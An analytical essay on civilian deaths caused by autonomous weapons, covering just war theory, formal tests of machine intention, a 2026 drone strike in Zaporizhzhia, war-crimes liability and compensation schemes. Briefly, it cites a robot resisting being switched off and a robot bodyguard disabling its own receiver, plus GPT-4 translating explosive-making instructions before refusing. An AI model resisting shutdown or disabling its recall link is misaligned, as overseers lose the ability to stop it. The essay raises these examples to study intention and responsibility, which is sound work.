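Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, report broad agreement in traditional just war theory that civilian deaths can be permissible if the attackers don't directly intend them and the military goal is important enough.

Michael Walzer thought the requirement not to intend civilian deaths was too easy to satisfy, because a soldier can sincerely regret such deaths without doing anything to prevent them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added that the attacker must try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to himself. One of his examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards and a comrade shouted down into one cellar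 twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman who was sheltering there with her family called out. If German soldiers had been in the cellar, the shouting would have given them time to come up shooting.

The bodyguard faced a similar choice at the bus stop, where shooting through the queue raised its chance of hitting the sniper from 90% to 91%. Suppose that shot kills somebody in the queue half the time. In 100 such fights it would stop one more sniper and kill about 50 people. If the sniper is dangerous enough, someone could argue that killing him justifies one bystander's death and that the 91% shot therefore meets all four conditions. Walzer's condition rules it out, because the safer shot costs almost nothing. (Many supporters of the doctrine would say that it already requires the less harmful option.)

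A robot can also shout a warning into a cellar. If a fighter comes up shooting, the army may lose only a machine, so it has less excuse than Richards would have had for not giving one.

One objection is that it's hard to say exactly what somebody intends. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite and claim they meant only to clear the opening and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this claim ridiculous, because blowing a man up is too close to killing him. But philosophers have never agreed on how closely an act and a harm must be connected for the harm to count as intended.

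Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon object that a person's intentions bear on his character, not on whether he may act. Two pilots might have the same bomb, target and expected number of civilian deaths, but one secretly hopes the civilians die. If the raid is justified, it would be odd for the commander to ground that pilot and send the other for that reason alone.

This seems right about that raid, but intentions also help predict what someone will do when the situation changes. If the civilians left the area before the raid, the pilot who wants them dead might follow them, while the other pilot would not. For the same reason, it matters in practice what goal a machine is pursuing.

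An attacker can also lie about what he intended. Walzer's condition helps because other people can check whether he accepted any risk or loss to spare civilians.

### Honest mistakes

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. US officials had tracked a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours before the strike. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake".

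Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes result from honest mistakes that excuse people from blame. In their view, a person is to blame if his action shows too little regard for the victim, even if he didn't know he was hurting anybody. He may have failed to notice because he didn't care enough to check.

Talbert and Wolfendale then apply this to the military as an institution. A drone pilot usually doesn't know why his superiors chose a target. The military has covered up or poorly investigated many earlier deaths, so the people planning the next strike can't learn from them. It also rarely questions the algorithms that help it find targets, although researchers have written extensively about the biases in these algorithms. Talbert and Wolfendale borrow the political scientist Neta Crawford's term "systemic collateral damage" for accidents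 that recur predictably because of how an organisation works.

They conclude that the United States falls far short of their standard for enough regard, which is to take at least as much care as it would accept from an enemy whose attacks endangered American civilians.

Other evidence supports the claim that many of these deaths are preventable. Crawford found that civilian deaths rose and fell as American rules changed, and in Afghanistan they fell once NATO forces prepared more carefully. In Uruzgan, the analysts' warning about children never reached the troops who made the decision, which is the kind of divided knowledge that Talbert and Wolfendale describe. The snipers who shot the farmer just after a firefight are more likely to have made an honest mistake, since they had little time to find out who he was.

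It is harder to show that the mistakes come from a lack of regard, because armies also repeatedly kill people they care about. American forces repeatedly hit their own side during the invasion of Iraq, and the Army already knew about one of the defects behind the Patriot losses. Few would conclude that the Army was indifferent to its own soldiers, so recurring mistakes can also come from haste, bad equipment or poor training. Talbert and Wolfendale present the lack of regard as an "if", but their main evidence for it is that the military hasn't fixed the failures. They also don't examine a sample of strikes, which the claim "few if any" seems to require.

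An army's response to a mistake is better evidence of how much it cares. After the Patriot losses, the Pentagon's advisers recommended changes to the system. After the strike that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in Somalia, the inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures. Procedures that allow a team to mistake a woman and a small child for one man obviously need to change. Talbert and Wolfendale welcome a 2022 Pentagon plan that includes measures against confirmation bias, though they wrote too early to know whether it would work.

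They accept that a pilot's belief may be honest and reasonable while the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures. The same is true of the bodyguard. If an army knows that the robot marks 1% of civilians as enemies, and would never let it patrol one of the army's own towns to find 100 fighters, by this standard the army can't call a villager's death abroad an honest mistake.

### Can a machine intend anything?

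The robot bodyguard that shoots the man holding a rake doesn't hate him and may have no thoughts at all. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) compares a weapon's "decision" to kill civilians with a computer's "decision" to freeze and delete somebody's work. People rarely think the computer meant to do it. If intent requires a mind and the robot has none, only the people who built or sent it can have intended anything.

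AI researchers often use a less demanding definition of intention, in which a system intends a result if that result is the reason it chose its action. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this with a definition in which an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

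For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The same test can separate two robots that both shoot a bystander. Each scores ten points for killing an enemy, loses one point per bullet and gives civilians no weight. One robot faces a sniper standing behind the bystander, and a shot through the bystander has a 90% chance of killing the sniper. The other is waiting for an enemy hiding in a house. If the bystander falls in the street, there is an 80% chance the enemy will run out to help him, and the robot can then kill the enemy with a second bullet.

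| Situation | Robot shoots the bystander | Robot doesn't shoot him, and he lives | Robot doesn't shoot him, but he dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper behind the bystander | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy hiding in the house | 0.8 × (10 − 1) − 1 = 6.2 | 0 | 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 7.2 |

If a stray shell were about to kill the bystander anyway, the robot facing the sniper would still shoot, because the bystander's death doesn't raise its score. By this test, it didn't intend to kill him. The robot outside the house would hold its fire and wait for the shell to kill him, so it did intend his death, as a means of drawing out the enemy.

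Many people make the same distinction in the trolley problem. They think it reasonable to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one man. They are less willing to divert it if the side track loops back towards the five and only his body will stop the trolley.

Engineers can also run the test without knowing how a system calculates its score. Ward and colleagues describe a program that had learned to play a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. An army could put the bodyguard in a simulator, have the bystander collapse before the bodyguard shoots, and see whether it still shoots.

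The test counts every necessary step in a plan as intended. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it must stay on to fetch coffee. By the same reasoning, a robot bodyguard that disables its receiver does so intentionally, even though nobody told it to.

This kind of test makes more sense the more a system behaves like a rational planner. It is of little use for a drone that dives on anything shaped like a propane tank. Such a drone might well dive on an empty, burnt-out tank too. If so, destroying fuel wasn't its aim, though it may have been the aim of the people who sent it.

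### What the test leaves out

The robot that shot through the bystander passes the test because it gives him no weight. It could shoot through fifty people and still intend none of their deaths. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. The test can therefore show that a robot isn't using civilians' deaths to achieve its goal, but not that it takes care to avoid them.

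It also counts the harm as unintended when a robot mistakes civilians for fighters. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, the bodyguard intends to kill the man with the rake but doesn't intend to kill a civilian. An army whose software mislabelled everybody in a village as fighters could therefore truthfully report that its robots never intended to kill a civilian.

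The result can depend on how the engineer describes the outcome, which is Foot's problem again. A wounded man calling for help would draw the enemy out of the house as well as a dead one would, so if the engineer lists "the bystander falls" and "the bystander dies" as separate outcomes, the robot intends only the fall.

Changes in behaviour can also mislead about intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues note that a naive use of their test would imply that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. GPT-4 may simply have been reacting to what he added.

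Blame needs its own measure, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base it on how much more likely an action made the harm than some alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have required a significant sacrifice. If the shot through the bus queue has a 50% chance of killing somebody and the safer shot has none, the blame is 0.5 before any reduction. They add that the probability needn't be the one the agent believed. A doctor who gives a patient a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings should be judged by the risk stated in them. A commander who never opens the report on how the robot performs in fog would likewise be judged by the error rate in the report.

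### When the total is predictable

Accidental and intended harm are hardest to separate when nobody intends any particular death but the designer knows roughly how many there will be. Suppose an army fields 5,000 robots, each of them fights ten times, and each engagement has a 0.5% chance of killing a civilian by mistake. The designer should expect about 250 civilian deaths. If the engagements are independent, the chance of fewer than 200 is less than one in 1,000.

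There is a good case for still calling these deaths accidents. The designer doesn't want them and couldn't say who will die or where. He would still field the robots if they never harmed a civilian, so he doesn't intend the deaths by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test.

People accept predictable deaths in other parts of life. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and a minister who opens a motorway can estimate how many will die on it, but hardly anyone thinks he intends to kill them. Doctors knew that the old smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, but they kept using it because smallpox killed around three in ten of those who caught it.

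But the people who run those risks usually gain from them. Drivers get where they want to go, and vaccination protected people from a much more dangerous disease. Most adults also have some choice, although a child beside a main road has very little. The villagers near the robots run the risk mainly for somebody else's benefit, and nobody asks them. They would gain from the robots if the army would really have bombed them otherwise and killed 500 of them.

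In Davey's article, the philosopher Peter Asaro says that self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, but their designers are trying to make them safe, whereas "with any kind of weapon, you're intending to do harm". A combat robot is built to kill, so when it kills the wrong person, it does what its makers designed it to do, but to somebody they didn't mean it to attack.

Asaro concludes that people who use a weapon have a special duty to make sure they use it only in legitimate circumstances. That seems right, but it doesn't make the 250 unintended deaths intended. The argument also fits some weapons better than others. A missile that shoots down other missiles over a city is there to protect the people below. They benefit from it much as they would from a vaccine, even though debris may fall on their homes.

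Each of these deaths can reasonably be called an accident, but the word fits the total poorly, because whoever approved the fleet expected about 250 deaths and went ahead. Not knowing who will die isn't much of an excuse, since a man who fires into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit either. Like the death at the market stall, the total is foreseen but not sought. The decision may still be right, but whoever made it has to show that the fleet achieves enough to justify 250 deaths. On Walzer's view, he must also accept losses to reduce the deaths, for example by making the robots take a second look even if some of them get shot while they do it.

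The officers who send the robots out one at a time can easily miss this. Each robot has only about a 5% chance of killing a civilian in its ten engagements. If one officer kept his robot at home, the other 4,999 would still be practically certain to kill somebody. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each officer's blame for the fact that civilians die in the campaign is therefore close to zero. They discuss the same problem with fishermen who together wipe out a fish stock. Each fisherman may bear very little blame, but the group bears nearly all of it, because together they could have prevented the collapse. For the robots, the people who could prevent the deaths are those who decide on the whole fleet.

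### The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 hit the wall of a building next to the petrol station. Nobody seems to have chosen that wall, so the place of the explosion, and therefore who died, was accidental. This could have happened without a malfunction, because the drone's software may have been unable to steer around the building.

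The software's target list is better evidence of what people intended than anything the drone did in its last seconds. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* notes that developers can train such systems to recognise categories as different as "military truck" and "person". This drone's reported targets were objects such as propane tanks, and none of the public accounts suggests that people were among them.

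The choice of a petrol station was deliberate. Ukrainian officials say Russia hit more than 200 of them in June and July, and CNN confirmed at least 30 videos of such attacks (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Russia's new target*). Russia aimed 54 strikes at petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia alone in the 24 days up to 27 July, according to the city's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko. They killed four people, probably including the three who died on 6 July, and injured 29. At that rate, anyone planning another strike had to expect that people would get hurt.

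Whether the attackers wanted people to get hurt depends on the campaign's purpose. The governor of Sumy, another Ukrainian region, said Russia was trying to disrupt logistics and fuel supplies to communities, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). If he is right, the attackers would have struck the station even if it had been empty, and they foresaw the deaths but did not seek them. A policeman wounded by a drone at a burning petrol station told CNN that the purpose was to spread fear and panic. The danger to people may then have been part of the plan, which would bring the deaths much closer to being intended.

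The policeman was helping at the fire when a second drone came down and hurt him. The attackers could have been waiting for rescuers, but Russia often sends these drones in groups, as it did on 6 July. Russia's leaders deny that their army deliberately attacks civilian infrastructure, but the denial is hard to believe after so many strikes on petrol stations.

Even if the attackers meant only to cut off fuel, the doctrine of double effect excuses the deaths only if destroying that fuel served an important enough military purpose. Kharchenko says the stations have no military significance. This may be too sweeping, since soldiers use petrol stations too, but so do evacuees and lorry drivers. Burning a few fuel pumps in a city achieves little militarily compared with the strong chance of killing or injuring somebody.

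Sending a drone that nobody could recall fits the case where somebody knows of a risk and ignores it. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, so the people who launched this one sent an experimental weapon to a place where they could expect drivers and staff. Jamming gave them a military reason to do without a radio link, but without the link nobody could turn the drone away when Tetiana Bubynets started to run.

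A link to a pilot might not have saved her, because a pilot ordered to hit the station could have seen her and attacked anyway. The missing link matters more if the attackers would have wanted to spare people, and there is little evidence that they would have. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting drones in Russian-occupied Crimea, and no deaths have come to light there so far. If one of them kills a civilian, it will again matter where its operators sent it and whether they could have called it back.

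## When is an accident a crime, and who answers for it?

The law of armed conflict has no special rule for accidents. According to van Benthem's *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, calling a civilian's death an accident has no legal effect, because whether the death was unlawful depends on which rule applies and what the attackers knew. An individual is guilty of a war crime only if he acted with a certain state of mind. A state can be responsible for a death even if no court could convict any of its soldiers.

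### What a prosecutor has to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Two of the war crimes listed in Article 8 could apply to a commander who sends out the bodyguard.

One war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The prosecutor has to show that the attack was part of an armed conflict, that the accused directed it, that civilians were its target, and that he intended to target them. Nobody has to die, as Gaeta notes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024). A master who sets the target profile to "anyone at the market" and launches the attack commits this crime even if every shot misses.

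The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander who destroys an apartment block to kill one sentry could be guilty of this even though his target is military, because the prosecutor doesn't have to show that he was aiming at civilians. The court can try this crime only if it was committed in a war between states, because the treaty's list of crimes in civil wars leaves it out.

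Article 30 sets the general standard of intent and knowledge. A person intends his conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who is practically certain that civilians will die meets this standard even if he hopes they won't, but not if he thinks only that they might die.

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses a different word, "wilfully". Under its Article 85, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). International tribunals have agreed. In the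 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal even held that it was enough if the attacker "should have been aware" that the victim was a civilian. Gaeta treats this as recklessness, though the wording sounds closer to negligence.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction at the ICC. Many scholars think not, because Article 30 doesn't mention it. Others reply that Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and that the word "intentionally" in Article 8 may set its own standard, which could cover someone who foresees a risk to civilians and accepts it. The court's judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga supports the first view. The judges treated the intent to attack civilians as a repetition of Article 30's rule on conduct, according to the Case Matrix Network, a database of international criminal law. A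 reckless commander could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the ICC's rules.

### Indiscriminate attacks

An attacker can also break the law without aiming at civilians, by not properly aiming at anything. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that

- the attackers don't direct at a specific military target,
- use a weapon that nobody can direct at one, or
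- use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

Disproportionate attacks also count as indiscriminate.

The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this idea to rockets. In May 1995 the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić ordered Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb from near the limit of their range, where they could land about a kilometre off target. The rockets scattered small bombs over the city, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The judges found that the rockets couldn't hit a specific target at this range and convicted him of attacking civilians.

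The bodyguard shoots roughly where it aims, but it often aims at the wrong people. In the town with 100 fighters, about half the people it marks are civilians, so an attack there looks indiscriminate. The same robot might be lawful in a trench that only soldiers use. Gaeta cites the lawyer William Boothby, who argues that a weapon that can't tell civilian objects from military ones isn't indiscriminate by nature if it is intended for use only where and when no civilian objects are present.

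States haven't agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether 50% or 70% would be enough and finds no settled answer.

The ICC can punish few such attacks, because the Rome Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack. Unless the attack was also disproportionate, the prosecutor must prove that the accused directed it at civilians. According to the Case Matrix Network, ICC judges have held that an indiscriminate attack doesn't automatically count as one directed at civilians, though the use of an indiscriminate weapon can help to prove that it was.

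### One commander and four versions of the facts

Suppose a commander releases the bodyguard in that town to kill the fighters. He has read that it wrongly marks 1% of civilians, and he knows that enemy jamming will stop him from recalling it. The robot marks 95 fighters and 99 civilians and shoots them all.

His guilt may depend on whether he worked out how many civilians the robot would mark. If he knew it would mark about 99, he was practically certain that it would shoot some. The prosecutor could then charge him with causing excessive harm, unless the fighters were important enough to justify so many deaths. The accused could argue that these deaths weren't incidental, since the robot aimed at each victim, but that would bring him closer to the crime of attacking civilians. Bo and colleagues think practical certainty is enough for that crime too. The Katanga judgment makes this less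 clear, because it requires that a person mean to attack civilians, and foreseeing the attack may not be enough.

But the commander may have thought that only 1% of the people the robot shot would be civilians, about one civilian alongside the 95 fighters. If he sincerely believed this, he would probably not be convicted, because Article 30 requires actual awareness. He would have been careless, but neither treaty makes carelessness alone a war crime. Some countries do punish it under their own laws.

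| Version of the facts | Commander | Designer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the 1% rate | Probably guilty if he understood what it meant for this town | Probably not guilty | Responsible |
| The designer hid the rate | Not guilty, unless he had other reasons for doubt | Perhaps guilty of an ordinary crime such as fraud | Probably responsible, but lawyers disagree |
| The designer left out the recall function | Much the same as in the first row | Not guilty, unless he meant to help a crime | Responsible, with less excuse |
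| The commander ignored warnings | Much more likely to be guilty | Easier to charge if he ignored them too | Responsible, and should investigate the commander |

The designer is hard to convict of a war crime even if he hid the error rate. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and he probably did his work in peacetime, before anyone had planned this war. A prosecutor could accuse him of helping the commander commit a crime, but a commander he deceived hasn't committed one. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and his purpose was to win a contract.

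Gaeta suggests another route, which no court has tested. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. If courts treated this as a personal duty of the people who develop and approve weapons, a serious failure to do so could be a crime.

Sending a robot that nobody can recall may breach the duty to take precautions, but the treaties don't make that breach a war crime. A prosecutor could use the breach only as evidence of what the commander intended.

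A working recall function could put the commander in more legal danger. If he watched the robot kill the first few civilians and didn't recall it, a prosecutor could argue that he committed the crime by failing to act. Bo and colleagues consider this unsettled, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about failures to act. Holding commanders liable in this way, like the lenient reading of the duty to cancel an attack, could reward armies for choosing weapons without a recall function.

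Ignored warnings affect the commander's liability the most. If an officer reports after the first hour that half the dead were carrying tools, and the commander then sends in a second robot, the commander can no longer say he misunderstood the error rate. Gaeta thinks someone who attacks with a weapon that has already struck the wrong people could have the intent the law requires. If the designer received the same report and said nothing, his silence would at least be connected to the war, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the designer's purpose.

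A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. The standard is lower, because it is enough that he "should have known" about them. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot can't commit one under current law. So it could apply to a general who let the commander send the second robot, but probably not to the commander of a robot that made an error by itself.

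### The accountability gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon does something terrible, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. The programmer may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and can't predict everything a machine that learns will do. The commander can't control what the machine chooses, and the more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

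Sparrow's argument applies much better to an unpredictable machine than to the bodyguard. Nobody knows whom the bodyguard will shoot by mistake, but its commander knows how often it will happen. Sparrow considered the reply that a commander accepts the risk of error, as he does with artillery, but thought this reply would fail once machines really made their own choices. The reply seems good for a robot with a fixed target profile and a known error rate.

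The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that soldiers already leave the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he sincerely believes it is an enemy tank isn't a criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. He expects them to make it smaller by misidentifying fewer targets than people do.

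Bo disputes the comparison itself. Armies mostly use people and machines together, so it is often impossible to tell which made a mistake. She cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an AI targeting system, mainly to check that the target was male. She also points to the lack of statistics on human errors. She does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. Like Talbert and Wolfendale, she thinks armies too often call systemic failures "mistakes". She thinks criminal law will have to focus more on known risks and on people who fail to supervise.

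Bo is right that Heller's prediction about accuracy is unproven. But much of Bo's evidence concerns systems that recommend targets to people, while Heller is defending weapons that select targets on their own. Bo shows that the gap already exists and that people should try to close it, but she doesn't show that such weapons would widen it.

There is a better reason to expect a wider gap. Some soldiers who shoot civilians are reckless or cruel, and a court can convict them. If a robot fires the same shot, nobody at the scene had a guilty mind, so the prosecutor has to find one among people who never saw the victim. In practice the difference may be small, because courts rarely try soldiers for such attacks. The robot's recordings could also narrow the gap by showing investigators what it detected and what its supervisor saw.

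Gaeta rejects one part of the gap. A crime requires an act as well as a state of mind, and some writers doubt that an attack the commander never intended is his act. She argues that whoever uses the weapon carries out the attack, even if the software chooses the wrong target, just as when any other weapon fails and hits civilians. On this view, the commander attacked the woman with the umbrella, and the court only has to decide what he knew and intended. Bo cites Gaeta for the view that it is unclear whose act this is, but Gaeta gives this answer after raising the question.

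This makes the prosecutor's work easier, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's argument. If the designer hid the error rate, the commander who carried out the attack still isn't guilty.

### What the state answers for

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders and whether or not a court could convict any of them. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a warring party that breaks the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it.

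The lawyer Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that this rule is hard to apply to fully autonomous weapons. If nobody can override the machine, she thinks, the link between any person's conduct and the violation is too weak. She would instead treat the machine as acting under the state's direction and control.

Gaeta replies that the rule doesn't depend on who or what caused the violation. States can act only through people, so the test is whether those people were acting for the state, and soldiers who launch a robot in a war clearly are. She also notes that Boutin accepts a fairly loose link for weapons that an operator can override, and Gaeta sees no reason to require a tighter one when the operator can't. Her reply seems correct, and it denies governments the excuse that nobody can explain what their software did.

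But the state must also have broken a rule, and harming a civilian doesn't always break one. Van Benthem writes that, on a narrow reading, the ban on attacking civilians covers attackers who know a person may be a civilian and go ahead anyway. A broad reading also covers those who should have been in doubt. If the designer had deceived the whole army and nobody there had reason to doubt him, the state wouldn't have broken the ban on either reading. Gaeta, however, thinks even an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't excuse the state. If the army's testers knew the rate and failed to pass it on, the state could hardly call its mistake reasonable.

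Proving any of this is hard because the attacking army holds most of the evidence. Victims usually can't bring an international claim themselves and need their government to do it. Most international courts can hear a case only if the other state has accepted their authority.

### No court has ruled yet

No court is known to have convicted or acquitted anyone over an attack by an autonomous weapon. Bo wrote in 2025 that there had been no war crimes prosecution involving such weapons or other AI targeting systems, and none seems to have begun since.

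The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia could one day lead to a prosecution. The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on the power grid. A prosecutor might not have to prove what the drone's software did. Attacking a civilian object is also a war crime, and on Gaeta's view the people who sent the drone to the petrol station carried out the attack, whichever object the software chose. The main dispute would be whether the station was a military target, and whether the people who sent the drone believed it was.

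A lawsuit over Iran Air 655 may be the closest a court has come to deciding who answers for such an accident. Relatives of the victims sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s combat system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because federal law bars claims that arise from combat. The court gave the companies the same protection and never decided whether Aegis was badly designed.

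Civilian courts have begun to deal with automated cars. Gaeta describes a Tesla driver whom a Californian court convicted after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The automation doesn't seem to have affected the verdict, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Bo worries about this pattern of blaming the nearest human. Studies of air crashes found that investigators did the same, even as machines took over more of the control. If courts treated weapons the same way, a junior operator with a few seconds to stop an attack might go to prison while the people who approved the robot were never charged.

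### Compensation without fault

In 1996, eight years after the deaths on flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility. The families received $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. The money came from a settlement between the two governments, which most families who lose someone in a war can't expect.

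The American law professor Rebecca Crootof wants to make such payments mandatory. In 2016 she proposed "war torts", which would require states to pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages.) By 2022 she had extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Families would still have to show which army had caused the harm, but not that anyone had meant it or been careless.

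Space law provides a precedent. A state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the state was. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

Payments could also make weapons safer if they were large enough. The designer expects the fleet of 5,000 robots to kill 250 civilians. At $300,000 for each death, the army would owe $75 million. Adding a second camera to every robot at $5,000 each would cost $25 million, and if the cameras prevented half the deaths, the army would save $37.5 million in payments. But if it paid only $5,000 for each death, which is closer to what American forces often paid in Afghanistan, the cameras would save it just $625,000, and it would have no financial reason to buy them.

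A rich army might treat the payments as a price for killing civilians and stop trying to avoid it. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so paying would not protect anyone from prosecution. That works for deliberate killing but is less reassuring for the 250 mistaken deaths, because a prosecutor would probably have no case over them.

Payments might also reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, since each civilian death would cost the attacker money. If armies had to pay only for harm caused by autonomous weapons, they might drop a bomb instead, killing more people but paying nothing. This is a good reason to prefer Crootof's later version.

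The biggest obstacle is that states would have to agree to it. The governments that expect to use such weapons the most would also expect to pay the most, and they have little reason to agree to pay for attacks that are lawful today. A government could still start alone by promising a fixed payment for every civilian its robots kill and letting outsiders check the recordings.
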